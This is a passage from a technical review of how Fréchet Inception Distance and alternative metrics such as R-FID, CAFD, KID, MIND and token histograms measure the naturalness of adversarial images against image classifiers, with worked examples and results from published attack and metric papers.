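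The change in ranking isn't a clean test of FID. The final used different images, and its scoring left out failed attempts, which the FID calculation had included. The machine score also combined FID with LPIPS and success. The table contains only the teams that people ranked highest, so it can't show how well the machine score predicted the human ranking among all the finalists.

Although the competition was for unrestricted attacks, the winner used bounded perturbations. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022) describes the method behind AdvRandom. Liu, Zhang and Zhang divided their classifiers into two groups and attacked the first with a small $L_\infty$ limit. If the second group still gave the true class a probability above a threshold, they raised the limit and tried again. In the competition, the limits ran from 4 to 64 brightness steps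 and the threshold was 1%, so each photograph got roughly the smallest change that was likely to transfer.

At least two of the other four teams also used $L_\infty$ limits. Advers tried many kinds of attack in Stage I and chose bounded perturbations because they had a higher machine score. This makes sense when the reference set is the clean images, because FID and LPIPS scores are then both better for images closer to the originals.

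### An FID of 57.8 for clean photographs

The November 2026 paper on the query-based diffusion attack has one of the more informative FID tables because it includes clean images. Chen and colleagues calculated FID on the same 1,000 images as the 2023 DiffAttack paper and used that paper's reference statistics, which come from the ImageNet validation set. The attacks scored between 57.6 and 94.0, and the clean images scored 57.8.

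Ordinary photographs score this badly mostly because 1,000 images are too few. The sampling error at this size, roughly estimated at 36 points, would account for more than half of the score. The rest may come from real differences between the two collections, or from processing, since the test images were shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels. It is unclear how separate the collections are, because Chen and colleagues describe the 1,000 images as ImageNet validation images, whereas the DiffAttack paper treats them as a distinct, ImageNet-compatible dataset.

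The photographs already had a score of 57.8 before any attack, so the table subtracts 57.8 from each score to leave only the attack's contribution. PI-FGSM and S²I-FGSM are bounded attacks, and NCF changes an image's colours. Accuracy is again the average over the eleven ordinary classifiers.

| Attack | Accuracy | FID | Excess over clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 57.8 | 0 |
| PI-FGSM | 44.3% | 94.0 | 36.2 |
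| S²I-FGSM | 41.9% | 77.2 | 19.4 |
| APA-GC | 17.7% | 72.0 | 14.2 |
| NCF | 58.4% | 67.6 | 9.8 |
| Query-based, runner-up guidance ($s = 2.5$) | 6.1% | 67.4 | 9.6 |
| NatADiff | 34.3% | 66.1 | 8.3 |
| DiffAttack | 39.4% | 65.4 | 7.6 |
| APA-SG | 28.0% | 65.2 | 7.4 |
| ACA | 38.6% | 64.8 | 7.0 |
| Query-based, runner-up guidance ($s = 1.5$) | 7.9% | 63.0 | 5.2 |
| Query-based, prompt search | 15.4% | 60.1 | 2.3 |
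| Query-based, no guidance (720 queries) | 12.1% | 59.6 | 1.8 |

Subtracting a constant doesn't change the order of the attacks, but it increases the relative differences between them. The unguided query-based attack has an FID 9% lower than DiffAttack's, but its excess is about a quarter of DiffAttack's. Runner-up guidance at full strength raises the FID by 13% and the excess more than fivefold, which puts both above DiffAttack's and ACA's. Most versions of the new attack therefore have both a higher success rate and a lower FID than the transfer attacks, but the strongest version does not.

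The excess is only a rough correction, because the sampling error also depends on the images, so an attack can change it. One unguided version of the query-based attack scored 57.6, slightly better than the clean photographs, but the attack probably did not make the images more natural.

Clean photographs are also the wrong baseline for NatADiff. It starts from noise, so part of its excess FID comes from Stable Diffusion, whose images would differ from photographs even without an attack. A fairer baseline would be unattacked Stable Diffusion images of the same classes. The other diffusion attacks have a similar problem because they pass each photograph through an autoencoder, which changes it before the attack begins.

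The excess doesn't measure closeness to the originals either. NatADiff's pictures are entirely new, but their excess is lower than that of NCF, which only recolours the originals. ACA redraws large parts of a scene and added an extra aircraft to one picture, yet it has the lowest excess of all the transfer attacks. With an outside reference set, an attack can replace everything in a picture with little increase in the excess if the replacements have similar statistics.

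### Do weak attacks score well?

Chen and colleagues' FIDs cover all 1,000 images, including those that the classifier still gets right. The FIDs in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, the DiffAttack paper, also cover every image, so an attack can have a good FID even if it rarely fools other classifiers. PerC-AL, an attack that limits the visible change in colour, had the best FID for every surrogate. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, its FID was 58.2, close to the clean score, but ten other classifiers still averaged 86.8% accuracy. With ConvNeXt, its FID was 57.7, just below the clean score. The paper sets PerC-AL aside when naming the best attack because it transfers so poorly.

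PerC-AL succeeded against its surrogate, cutting ResNet-50's accuracy from 92.7% to 6.5%. Its FID is low because its changes are tiny, and tiny changes rarely transfer to other models. An attack that makes large changes to a few images and returns the rest untouched can have a similar FID.

A single feature is enough to show the second effect. Suppose the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the originals, and a successful attack raises it by 2. If every attack succeeds, the squared distance from the originals is $2^2 = 4$. If only 20% succeed and the other images stay the same, the mean rises by 0.4 and the variance becomes $1 + 0.2 \times 0.8 \times 4 = 1.64$. The squared distance is then

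$$0.4^2 + (\sqrt{1.64} - 1)^2 \approx 0.24.$$

The successful images are just as distorted as before, but the score is about seventeen times lower.

Some attacks change even the images that fail to fool the classifier. In Chen and colleagues' method, each round of updates stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, so the images that take longest to fool it may change the most. Including the failed images could then raise the FID.

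Their experiments suggest that weakening this attack improves its FID only slightly. With the latent change limited to 0.02, the average accuracy of two classifiers was 78.9% and the FID was 57.7. Raising the limit to 0.1 cut the accuracy to 22.4% but raised the FID only to 59.9. Two attacks can also have almost the same FID when one rarely succeeds and the other usually does. Runner-up guidance alone rarely succeeded and had an FID of 59.5, while latent updates alone usually succeeded and had an FID of 59.9.

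For other attacks, FID rises more as the attack becomes more successful. DiffAttack's excess FID was 4.5 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, when other classifiers kept 65.4% accuracy, and 15.5 points with ConvNeXt, when they kept 22.2%. As Latent-HSJA's query budget grew from 360 to 7,200, its images moved closer to the originals. Its FID improved from 67.5 to 60.9, but ResNet-50's accuracy recovered from 37.9% to 45.2%.

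Weak attacks can also have poor FID scores. NCF and PI-FGSM left accuracy higher than the other attacks in the table did, yet their excess FIDs were 9.8 and 36.2. A low FID should be reported with the attack's success rate, though a low success rate doesn't explain every low FID.

One remedy is to score only the successful images, as the judges did in the competition's final. Liu and colleagues also separate the two quantities, multiplying the success rate by the average reward for small changes among the images that fooled the classifier. This is harder with FID, because attacks with different success rates give samples of different sizes. The version of Chen and colleagues' attack with the 0.02 limit changed only about 140 of the 1,000 predictions from right to wrong, and 140 images are far too few for an FID against an outside collection. A fair comparison needs the same number of successful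 images from each attack, and also the FID of those images before the attack, since the photographs that are easiest to attack may be unusual to begin with.

### What an FID report needs to state

A reader can't interpret an FID for adversarial images without the following details:

- Which images are in the reference set, how many there are, and whether they include the originals.
- How many attacked images the score covers, whether failures count, and which surrogate or target classifier the attack used.
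- The FID of the same number of unattacked images, processed in the same way. For an attack that edits photographs, these are the originals, preferably with a second score for originals that have only passed through the autoencoder. For an attack that generates images from scratch, they are the generator's ordinary output for the same classes.
- The success rate at the same settings, ideally at several attack strengths, because one FID shows only one point on the trade-off.
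- The feature network and layer, the software, the resizing method and the file format.
- How much the score varies when the source images change.

Few papers cover the last point. Chen and colleagues repeated their attack with three random seeds and found that the FID had a standard deviation of at most 0.1. The attack therefore gives consistent results on those 1,000 photographs, but a different 1,000 could shift both the clean score and the excess. Researchers should repeat the calculation on several sets of originals before attributing a difference of one or two points to the attack.

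## Does a low FID show that adversarial images are natural?

A paper that cites a low FID as evidence that its adversarial images look natural makes four assumptions:

- Images with similar Inception features look similar to people.
- Two sets of features with nearly the same mean and covariance have nearly the same distribution.
- If a set of images matches a set of real ones, the individual images look real.
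- If the whole set matches, the images of each class also match real images of that class.

All four can fail. Some known failures occur only when someone deliberately manipulates FID. Others happen by accident, and those are the bigger worry for published results.

### Do Inception features track what people see?

*Latent Magic* (Zheng, 2023) argues that FID is unsuitable for judging attacks because adversarial images can also fool Inception-v3, the image classifier whose features FID uses. An attack that targets Inception changes those features, so the score no longer reflects how different the images look to people.

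The network's design makes this objection hard to avoid. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) points out that Inception turns its 2,048 features into class scores in a single linear step. An attack can therefore change the scores only by changing the features, so any image that fools Inception but not people has features that don't match what people see in it.

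Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, measured how large the disagreement can get. For each ImageNet photograph $x$, they looked for the small change $\delta$ that moves the Inception features $\phi$ as far as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\|_2.$$

The attack used 100 steps of PGD and could change each pixel value by at most 0.01, which is less than 3/255 of the brightness range. People can't see the changes, but the FID between the photographs and the altered copies was 7,929. Halving the limit still gave an FID of 3,013.

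They also made the score misleadingly low. They adjusted images of random noise until each one's features nearly matched those of a real photograph. The results still looked like noise, but their FID against ImageNet was 1.05, which would normally count as excellent for a generator. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, report an FID of 1.68 for real ImageNet validation photographs against the training set. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because each noise image copied the features of a photograph in the reference set.

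No attacker would use images of pure noise, but *AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a more realistic example. It trained a single noise pattern to lower the FID when added to every image from a fixed generator that already made good images. The pattern is clearly visible, but it lowered the FID from 3.31 to 2.56. An attack generator that used Inception features in its loss to keep its images "natural" could learn to lower the FID in the same way.

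The features can also mislead when nobody has attacked Inception. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed the statistics of 49,999 generated images, added one more, and used the gradient of FID to find which parts of the added image most affected the score. For faces from StyleGAN2, these parts were usually outside the face, on objects such as seat belts, bow ties and mortarboards. ImageNet has no class for people, so Inception's training didn't require it to recognise what makes a face look right. In the same test on cats, which have several ImageNet classes, the important parts were much more concentrated on the animal. FID may therefore be a poor measure of how natural the faces look in attacks on face recognition, such as Ahmadieh and Karimian's.

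Liu, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *An Improved Evaluation Framework for Generative Adversarial Networks*, give a simple example with faces. They damaged 10,000 CelebA photographs in three ways:

| Damage | FID | How the faces look to people |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of up to 33 brightness steps | 75.9 | Best |
| Seven of 64 squares covered with a flat colour | 74.3 | Worse |
| Face cut into 16 squares, with two random swaps | 70.9 | Worst |

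FID ranks them in the opposite order. One likely reason is that Inception averages each feature over an 8 × 8 grid before FID uses it. This discards most of the information about where things are, so a face with an eye in the wrong place can have nearly the same features as an intact one.

### Replacing Inception with an adversarially trained version

If the problem is that small perturbations fool Inception, one remedy is to use a version that resists them. Alfarra and colleagues trained Inception adversarially on ImageNet and used its features to compute a score they call R-FID. The table compares FID with R-FID, using the more robust of their two networks. In the first two rows, the attack always targeted the network that computes the score.

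| Images compared | FID | R-FID |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs and copies with changes of at most 0.01 | 7,929 | 4.5 |
| ImageNet photographs and optimised noise images | 1.05 | 340 |
| Real faces and StyleGANv2 faces | 2.65 | 113.8 |

R-FID is much harder to manipulate in either direction. It also rises with ordinary damage, from 16.7 to 198.3 as stronger Gaussian noise was added to ImageNet photographs.

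But the protection weakens quickly as the attacker's limit increases. With changes of up to 0.03, or just under eight brightness steps, the attack raised R-FID to 264.6, higher than the 198.3 for photographs with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.4, even though that noise is far more visible. Many attacks allow changes of 8 to 16 steps, so a high R-FID could still exaggerate the damage.

The result for StyleGANv2 is also hard to interpret. Its faces look convincing, yet their R-FID was 113.8, while two separate groups of real faces scored 0.006 against each other. Alfarra and colleagues see this as a strength, because R-FID separates generated images from real ones more clearly. But it also means the score responds strongly to differences people may barely notice. For an attack that uses a generator, most of the R-FID could come from the generator rather than the attack.

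A robust network may also be insensitive to changes that people notice, because it is trained to be insensitive to small changes, and a small change can alter what an image shows. Finally, R-FID replaces only the features used in FID. It still reduces them to a mean and a covariance, a limitation that Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge.

### Are the mean and covariance enough?

An equal mix of −1 and +1 has an FID of zero against a bell curve, but that example might seem too artificial to matter. Liu and colleagues built a similar one from the features of real handwritten digits:

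1. Find the principal components of the features. These are uncorrelated directions, ordered by how much the features vary along them.
2. Rescale each component to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
3. For every image, swap the values of the first two components.
4. Undo the rescaling and convert the components back to features.

After step 2, the components are uncorrelated and have the same mean and variance, so the swap doesn't change these statistics. Step 4 then restores the original mean and covariance exactly, so the FID is zero whatever the features look like.

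The distribution itself can change a lot. Suppose the first component splits the digits into two clusters, at −1 and +1, and the second component's values follow a bell curve. After the swap, the clusters are in the second component and the bell curve is in the first, so an image that was clearly in one cluster may now have a combination of features that no real digit has.

To detect such changes, Liu and colleagues proposed the Class-Aware Fréchet Distance (CAFD), which computes a mean and covariance for each class and averages the resulting distances. They computed the features with a small digit classifier instead of Inception. When they swapped the components for the MNIST test set, the FID stayed at 0 but the CAFD rose from 0 to 539.8. For comparison, the MNIST training set has a CAFD of 99.8 against the test set.

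They then constructed images with approximately the swapped features. Many of these look like several digits at once and are hard to read. Their FID was 72.8 instead of 0 because the features weren't matched exactly. But a partly trained GAN had almost the same FID, 73.1, even though its digits were much clearer. The CAFD was higher for the constructed digits, at 468.6 compared with 201.4 for the GAN's.

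Changing the mix of classes can also lower FID without improving any image, and it is much easier to do by accident than swapping principal components. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues counted how many real images Inception assigned to each ImageNet class, then selected generated images to match those counts. On five datasets, this reduced StyleGAN2's FID by about 10%.

They got much larger reductions by selecting images to lower FID directly. They generated 250,000 images, weighted them to minimise FID, and drew 50,000 with probabilities proportional to the weights. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78 for faces and from 12.96 to 3.59 (a 72% drop) for pictures of places.

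The generator and its images hadn't changed, though an improvement of that size would normally be a breakthrough. Images with the largest weights had visible artifacts about as often as images with the smallest weights. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured the same selections with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, the distance for faces fell by only 4.3%.

The lower FID was accurate in a narrow sense, because the selected images did match the reference set more closely in Inception's features, but it doesn't show that they looked more natural. The selection also misleadingly lowered the Kernel Inception Distance, which uses the same features but isn't limited to their mean and covariance. Describing the distribution more fully therefore wouldn't solve this problem without better features.

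The class mix can distort comparisons by accident. For example, *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (2023) reports that StyleSwin generates better images of celebrity faces than the diffusion model DDPM, but that DDPM gets a better FID. Inception assigns DDPM's faces to ImageNet classes in proportions closer to those for real faces.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found another case in Projected FastGAN, a GAN whose discriminator uses a network pre-trained on ImageNet. Projected FastGAN's FID was similar to StyleGAN2's, but its faces had many more distortions. The researchers think the pre-trained network led the generator to reproduce the features that matter for ImageNet classes. They suspect that using an ImageNet classifier during sampling could have a similar effect. Guided diffusion attacks such as AdvDiff and NatADiff use one this way, but nobody seems to have measured how much this affects their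 FIDs.

### Does a matching set contain only natural images?

FID describes a whole set, so a few bad images hardly affect it. Suppose that one feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in real images. An attack leaves most images natural but turns a share $p$ of them into junk, for which the feature has a mean of 10 and the same standard deviation. The whole set then has a mean of $10p$ and a variance of $1 + 100p(1-p)$, so its squared distance from the real images is

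$$(10p)^2 + \left(\sqrt{1+100\,p(1-p)}-1\right)^2.$$

| Share of junk | Mean | Variance | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 1.99 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 5.7 |
| 100% | 10 | 1 | 100 |

If 1% of the images in a set are junk, the FID is less than a five-hundredth of what it would be if all of them were. In a test on 1,000 images, that 1% would be ten images that anyone could reject at a glance, and they might be the only ones that fool the classifier.

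The score can even favour the set with more flawed images, because FID rewards variety as well as quality. Alfarra and colleagues showed this with truncation, a common way to trade variety for quality in StyleGANv2. The generator mixes the code for each face, $w$, with the average code, $\bar w$:

$$w' = \alpha w + (1-\alpha)\,\bar w.$$

With $\alpha = 0.7$, the faces are closer to the average and have fewer artifacts, and the FID is 21.81. With $\alpha = 1$, the codes are unchanged and the FID is 2.65. With $\alpha = 1.3$, the codes move away from the average, which produces many more artifacts, and the FID is 9.31. The faces with the fewest artifacts therefore have by far the worst FID.

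That is acceptable if the aim is to reproduce the full variety of the training data. But an attacker who wants each image to pass as a photograph would choose $\alpha = 0.7$, even though another setting has a better FID. R-FID doesn't fix this, because the faces at 0.7 also had a slightly worse R-FID than those at 1.

The best generators provide more direct evidence that images can have a low FID without looking as realistic as photographs. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned generators to minimise the Fréchet distance itself, and the lowest FID they reached on ImageNet was 0.72. Their strongest generator in a human study had an FID of about 0.77, less than half the 1.68 of real validation photographs, but people still preferred the photographs.

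Direct optimisation may have exaggerated the mismatch, because it rewards a generator for exploiting weaknesses in FID. But several generators that never trained on FID also score below 1.5, and Yang and colleagues say that people can clearly tell such images from real ones. A generator can therefore have a lower FID than real photographs without making images that look as real.

### Does a match over all images imply a match within each class?

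An adversarial image has to keep its intended class, but FID ignores classes. Suppose that a feature has a mean of −5 for cats and +5 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. A generator makes equal numbers of both, but one in ten of the images intended as cats shows a dog, and vice versa. The whole set still contains equal numbers of cats and dogs, so its squared distance from the real images is zero. Among the images intended as cats, however, 10% are dogs, whose mean is ten units away. The squared distance for that class is therefore 5.7, the same as with 10% junk.

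A targeted attack on Inception could cause the same cancellation without changing what people see. If it swapped the features of the cat pictures with those of the dog pictures, FID would stay near zero even though Inception misclassified every image.

The problem is more than theoretical for diffusion models that use a classifier for guidance. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, a study from July 2026, explain how guidance can push images off the data manifold. As in Zhang and colleagues' attack, the classifier works on the model's current estimate of the finished picture. Let $a$ be the weight of the clean picture $x$ in the noisy mixture $z$, and $1-a$ the weight of the noise $n$. If the model estimates the noise as $\hat n$, the estimated picture is

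$$\hat x = \frac{z-(1-a)\,\hat n}{a} = x + \frac{1-a}{a}\,(n-\hat n), \qquad z = a\,x+(1-a)\,n.$$

Any error in the noise estimate is multiplied by $(1-a)/a$, which is 1 halfway through, when $a = 0.5$, and 19 near the start, when $a = 0.05$. In the early steps, the classifier therefore computes its gradient on a badly wrong picture. The gradient pushes the sample in a bad direction, and the next step starts from the damaged result. These early steps also determine the picture's overall layout, and the model's tendency to pull samples back towards natural images is weakest there.

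The multiplier would matter less if the noise estimate became almost perfect near the start, where the mixture is nearly all noise. Lee and Lee cite evidence that the estimate doesn't become that accurate. A model that estimates the clean picture directly avoids the multiplier. A third type of model estimates the velocity, $x - n$, and multiplies its errors by $1-a$, which is never more than 1.

They first compared the three types on a simple problem in which all valid points lie close to two crossed lines. The networks had the same design and training. When they placed the lines in a 512-dimensional space and applied strong guidance, 93.3% of samples from the model that estimates the clean data stayed near the lines, compared with 21.5% from the velocity model and 0.5% from the noise model.

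They then guided large ImageNet models towards 143 bird species, using one classifier for guidance and another to check the results. Each test used 9,152 images. They calculated one FID against all of ImageNet and another, which they call Child FID, against about 90,000 photographs of birds. The table compares a noise model, DiT, with a clean-image model, JiT-H, at guidance strengths where the checking classifier recognised the intended species equally often.

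| Model | Classifier accuracy | FID against ImageNet | Child FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | about 26.6% | 6.7 | 38.1 |
| JiT-H | about 26.6% | 6.9 | 32.9 |

The two models have almost the same accuracy and ordinary FID, but JiT-H's child FID is better by 5.2 points. Ordinary FID can miss such differences because its reference set is ImageNet. As guidance succeeds, the images move away from ImageNet's general mix and towards particular species, so their FID against ImageNet can rise even if every bird looks perfect.

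Child FID can also fail to detect repetitive images. With stronger guidance, DiT's images often repeated the same poses and dark backgrounds. The FID against ImageNet, the broader reference set, worsened to 14.2, but Child FID improved slightly, to 36.7.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of what each model estimates. JiT-H is larger than DiT and works on pixels, whereas DiT works in an autoencoder's latent space. A fairer comparison is between DiT and SiT, a velocity model with the same architecture and latent space. SiT's Child FID was 34.7 at the same accuracy, which supports the theory.

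More importantly for attacks, Child FID combines all 143 species into one set, so it tests whether the images look like birds in general, not whether each one shows the intended species. If a model drew every goldfinch as a hummingbird and every hummingbird as a goldfinch, the score wouldn't change.

A class-level test has to compare each class separately, as CAFD does. But the original CAFD sorts images by a classifier's predicted probabilities, which is a mistake for adversarial images. If the attack made that classifier read a "3" as an "8", the image would count towards the statistics for "8". Researchers should sort the images by intended class and compute the features with a classifier that the attack doesn't fool.

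*Deceptive Diffusion* (2024) trained diffusion models on MNIST digits attacked with PGD, so that the models would generate new adversarial digits directly. It used a class-aware distance, computed from 128 features of a digit classifier, to measure how far each set of generated or attacked digits was from ordinary MNIST. Digits from the model trained only on attacked data were about as far from ordinary MNIST as the attacked digits were. The paper takes this as a sign that the model imitates attacked data well. But two sets can be equally far from a third and still be very different from each other, so comparing the generated digits directly with the attacked ones would be better evidence.

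Class-level FID scores are impractical for most ImageNet attacks because each class has too few images. A test on 1,000 images has an average of one per class, and even 50,000 images would provide only 50 per class, which is far too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features.

### Can a high FID be harmless?

An attack can raise FID without visibly damaging the images, as the one that scored 7,929 did. That attack targeted Inception's features directly, but an attack on another network might have a similar, milder effect. Some attacks fool nearly all convolutional classifiers, whichever one they used as a surrogate, so they probably fool Inception too. The better an attack transfers, the more it may disturb FID through changes that people can't see. This might partly explain why the 2023 DiffAttack had a higher FID with surrogates that made it transfer better.

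Zheng makes a broader claim, that FID and other measures based on neural networks are always unfair to adversarial images. Zheng argues that these images look like the originals but lie outside the original distribution, so the measures penalise a difference that doesn't matter to people. The claim is too strong, because FID responds only if Inception's features change, and fooling one classifier doesn't always change another's features much. PerC-AL, for example, usually fooled its surrogate but had almost the same FID as clean photographs.

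FID can also rise while individual images improve. Lee and Kim call this sign reversal in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (October 2026). They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate images from the captions in COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. More denoising steps improved the images' average ImageReward, an automatic score that reflects human preferences, but made FID worse.

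To find out why, they split FID into contributions from different directions in feature space. For points $X$ and $Y$ in the best pairing of the two Gaussians, the contribution of a direction $w$ is the average squared gap along it:

$$\mathrm{FD}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot(X-Y))^2\big].$$

For any full set of perpendicular directions of length 1, the contributions add up to the FID. At 50 steps, the FID was 14.6, and a single direction accounted for 24% of it. Lee and Kim compared this direction with a list of visual concepts and found that it mostly represents how simple the composition is. COCO photographs are often cluttered, while Stable Diffusion images tend to show one clear subject. This direction also accounted for about two thirds of the increase in FID with more steps.

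The images therefore moved away from COCO mainly because their compositions became simpler, which people may not mind. An attack that removes background clutter could likewise raise the FID without making images look less natural. An attack might also lower the FID by making images more cluttered and less convincing, which weakens a low FID as evidence of naturalness. Splitting the score this way would help attack researchers see what their FID measures, though the concept labels are only approximate. The best combination of concepts had a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the main direction, where 1 is a perfect match.

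Yang and colleagues found a similar reversal when they fine-tuned the same generator with different networks' features. Inception's features lowered its FID from 3.31 to 0.81, while those of SigLIP, a newer network trained on images and text, raised it from 3.31 to 7.71. Both versions produced better-looking images than the original, but objects in the SigLIP version's images had better structure than those in the Inception version's, despite the higher FID.

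### Where FID works best

FID is most reliable for comparing versions of the same method. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues say that very high values are a fairly reliable sign of failed training, and that FID works well for tracking a single training run. They add that when researchers lower FID by adjusting a model's settings, the images usually look better. They base this partly on the experience of people who have trained more than 10,000 generative models. Problems arise mainly when researchers compare different architectures or training methods, because one may happen to reproduce ImageNet-related features more closely.

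For attacks, the nearest equivalent is to run one method at several strengths, or a few closely related methods, on the same photographs with one fixed FID protocol. The results then have similar small-sample error and, if the attack only edits the photographs, a similar mix of subjects. If FID rises steadily with the attack's strength, the changes are probably becoming more noticeable, at least on average. Comparing photographs altered by bounded perturbations with images generated from scratch by a diffusion model is much less informative, because their FIDs can differ for many reasons besides how natural the images look.

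Even a careful comparison is reliable only if the attack hasn't fooled Inception. Images made with a different surrogate may still transfer to Inception, so researchers can check by reporting its accuracy on the attacked images. If one attack leaves the accuracy almost unchanged and another reduces it to 10%, the difference in their FIDs may come from the attacks' effects on Inception's features rather than from visible damage.

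But good accuracy doesn't prove that the features are reliable. Inception would probably assign Alfarra and colleagues' noise images to the same classes as the photographs they imitate, because the two have nearly the same features. Someone still has to look at the images. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also recommend confirming any improvement in FID with features from a network that didn't train on ImageNet.

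## Other automatic measures of naturalness

The alternatives to FID fall into three groups. Some compare two sets of images, as FID does, to assess distributional match. Others compare an altered image with its original to assess closeness. A few score a single image for realism. None of the measures below assesses label validity, because none takes the intended class as an input.

### Fréchet distances on other features

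The Fréchet formula works with any network that turns an image into a list of numbers. Two common replacements for Inception are CLIP and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. Each network gives distances on a different scale. When Yang and colleagues compared real ImageNet validation photographs with the training set, the distance was 1.68 with Inception features, 5.60 with CLIP and 14.19 with DINOv2. Images from a generator called pMF-B scored 3.31, 130.6 and 143.7, which is about 2, 23 and 10 times the distance for real photographs.

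These ratios are the basis of their remedy for FID's most awkward result, that the best generators beat real photographs although people can still tell the two apart. For a feature network $\phi$, let $\mathrm{FD}_\phi$ be the Fréchet distance on its features. The normalised ratio for a generated set $G$ is

$$\mathrm{FDr}_\phi = \frac{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(G,\ \text{training set})}{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(\text{validation set},\ \text{training set})}.$$

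The final measure, $\mathrm{FDr}^6$, averages the ratios for six networks: Inception, CLIP, DINOv2, ConvNeXt, MAE and SigLIP. Real validation photographs score exactly 1. Every generator Yang and colleagues tested scored above 1, including those with a better FID than the photographs. The measure also separates generators with nearly equal FIDs. LightningDiT and the pixel version of Drift-L have FIDs of 1.42 and 1.43, but $\mathrm{FDr}^6$ scores of 4.57 and 10.51.

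The average can hide large differences between networks. The best generator at the standard image size scored 1.89, the average of ratios of 0.35 for MAE, 0.46 for Inception, 0.57 for ConvNeXt, 1.74 for DINOv2, 2.46 for SigLIP and 5.77 for CLIP. Its images were still closer to the training set than real photographs were by the first three measures, and CLIP's ratio made up half of the total, so a different choice of networks could have given a very different score.

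Yang and colleagues didn't test the ratio on adversarial images. An attack paper could divide by the score of the clean photographs instead, but with 1,000 images, sampling error would inflate both the numerator and the denominator and bring the ratio closer to 1. In the November 2026 comparison of diffusion attacks, the Inception ratio would be 1.63 for the worst attack and 1.03 for the unguided query-based one. The choice of surrogate also affects the ratios. The dSVA attack disrupts the features of MAE and of DINO, DINOv2's predecessor, so it could raise two of the six ratios through changes that people barely notice. An adversarially trained network, as in R-FID, should be less sensitive to such changes.

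### Kernel distances

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares images two at a time. A kernel $k(x,y)$ gives the similarity of two lists of features, and the squared MMD is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ come from one set and $y$ and $y'$ from the other. It is large if images resemble others in their own set more than those in the other set. Unlike FID, it has an unbiased estimate, which is useful for small sets of attacked images.

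The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) uses Inception features and the kernel $(x\cdot y/2048+1)^3$. With a single feature, the kernel is $(xy+1)^3 = 1+3xy+3x^2y^2+x^3y^3$, and the squared MMD becomes

$$3\,(\Delta\,\text{mean})^2 + 3\,(\Delta\,\text{mean square})^2 + (\Delta\,\text{mean cube})^2,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two sets. KID therefore adds the third power to what FID compares, but the equal mix of −1 and +1 still scores zero against a bell curve, because the cubes average zero in both.

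CMMD uses CLIP features and a Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/\sigma)$, which can distinguish any two distributions. With $\sigma=2$, the same example gives $0.568+0.577-1.101=0.044$. With $\sigma=200$, the result is practically zero, because such a wide kernel detects little except differences between the means. Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* that a badly chosen width can greatly increase the number of images needed to detect a difference.

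### The Monge Inception Distance

The Monge Inception Distance (MIND), which Berthet and colleagues proposed in May 2026, reduces the comparison to one dimension. It picks a random direction $u$ in feature space, projects both sets onto it, sorts the two lists of numbers and pairs them in order. If the projections are 1, 5, 2 for one set and 4, 0, 3 for the other, the sorted lists are 1, 2, 5 and 0, 3, 4, and the average squared gap is 1. With $M$ directions, $n$ images in each set and $d$ features,

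$$\mathrm{MIND} = \frac{3d}{Mn}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\mathrm{sort}(u_i\cdot X)_j-\mathrm{sort}(u_i\cdot Y)_j\big)^2.$$

The factor $3d$, about 6,000 for Inception, only brings the scores close to FID's scale. With unlimited images and directions, MIND is zero only if the two feature distributions are identical.

MIND reliably separated real from generated images with 5,000 images per set, whereas FID needed more than 10,000. With at least 5,000 images, it was also better than FID at ranking levels of blur, faint squares pasted onto the pictures, and sets with a few per cent of celebrity faces mixed in. A Gaussian-kernel MMD did equally well in those tests.

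Berthet and colleagues also attacked the measures. They took 4,096 copies of one picture and changed each copy so that its Inception features moved towards one of the points in their zero-FID construction. The changes were not visible, but FID fell to 11.2% of its original value, the MMD to 12.2% and MIND to 31.1%.

MIND was the most robust measure, but an attack on only the mean and covariance still reduced its value by more than two thirds. This may be partly because high-dimensional data projected onto a random direction often has a nearly normal distribution, whatever the data's structure. An attack on MIND itself might do more damage. The experiments didn't include images made to fool a classifier, and any attack that disturbs Inception's features could affect MIND as it affects FID.

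### Comparing visual tokens

Jia and colleagues argue that changing the feature network or the distance formula isn't enough. Networks trained for recognition learn to ignore differences in texture and sharpness, which people notice. Their Codebook Histogram Distance instead converts each image into 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096. If $h_r$ and $h_g$ are the token frequencies in the real and generated sets, the first half of the measure is

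$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\big\|\sqrt{h_r}-\sqrt{h_g}\big\|_2.$$

The second half applies the same formula to pairs of neighbouring tokens, and the final score is the average of the two halves. In a test on 1,000 images, the score rose steadily over ten levels of damage, including damage from shuffled blocks. This is encouraging because FID had ranked faces with swapped squares above faces with noise. But the test used ordinary distortions, and an attack might also change the tokens without visibly changing the image.

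### Precision and recall

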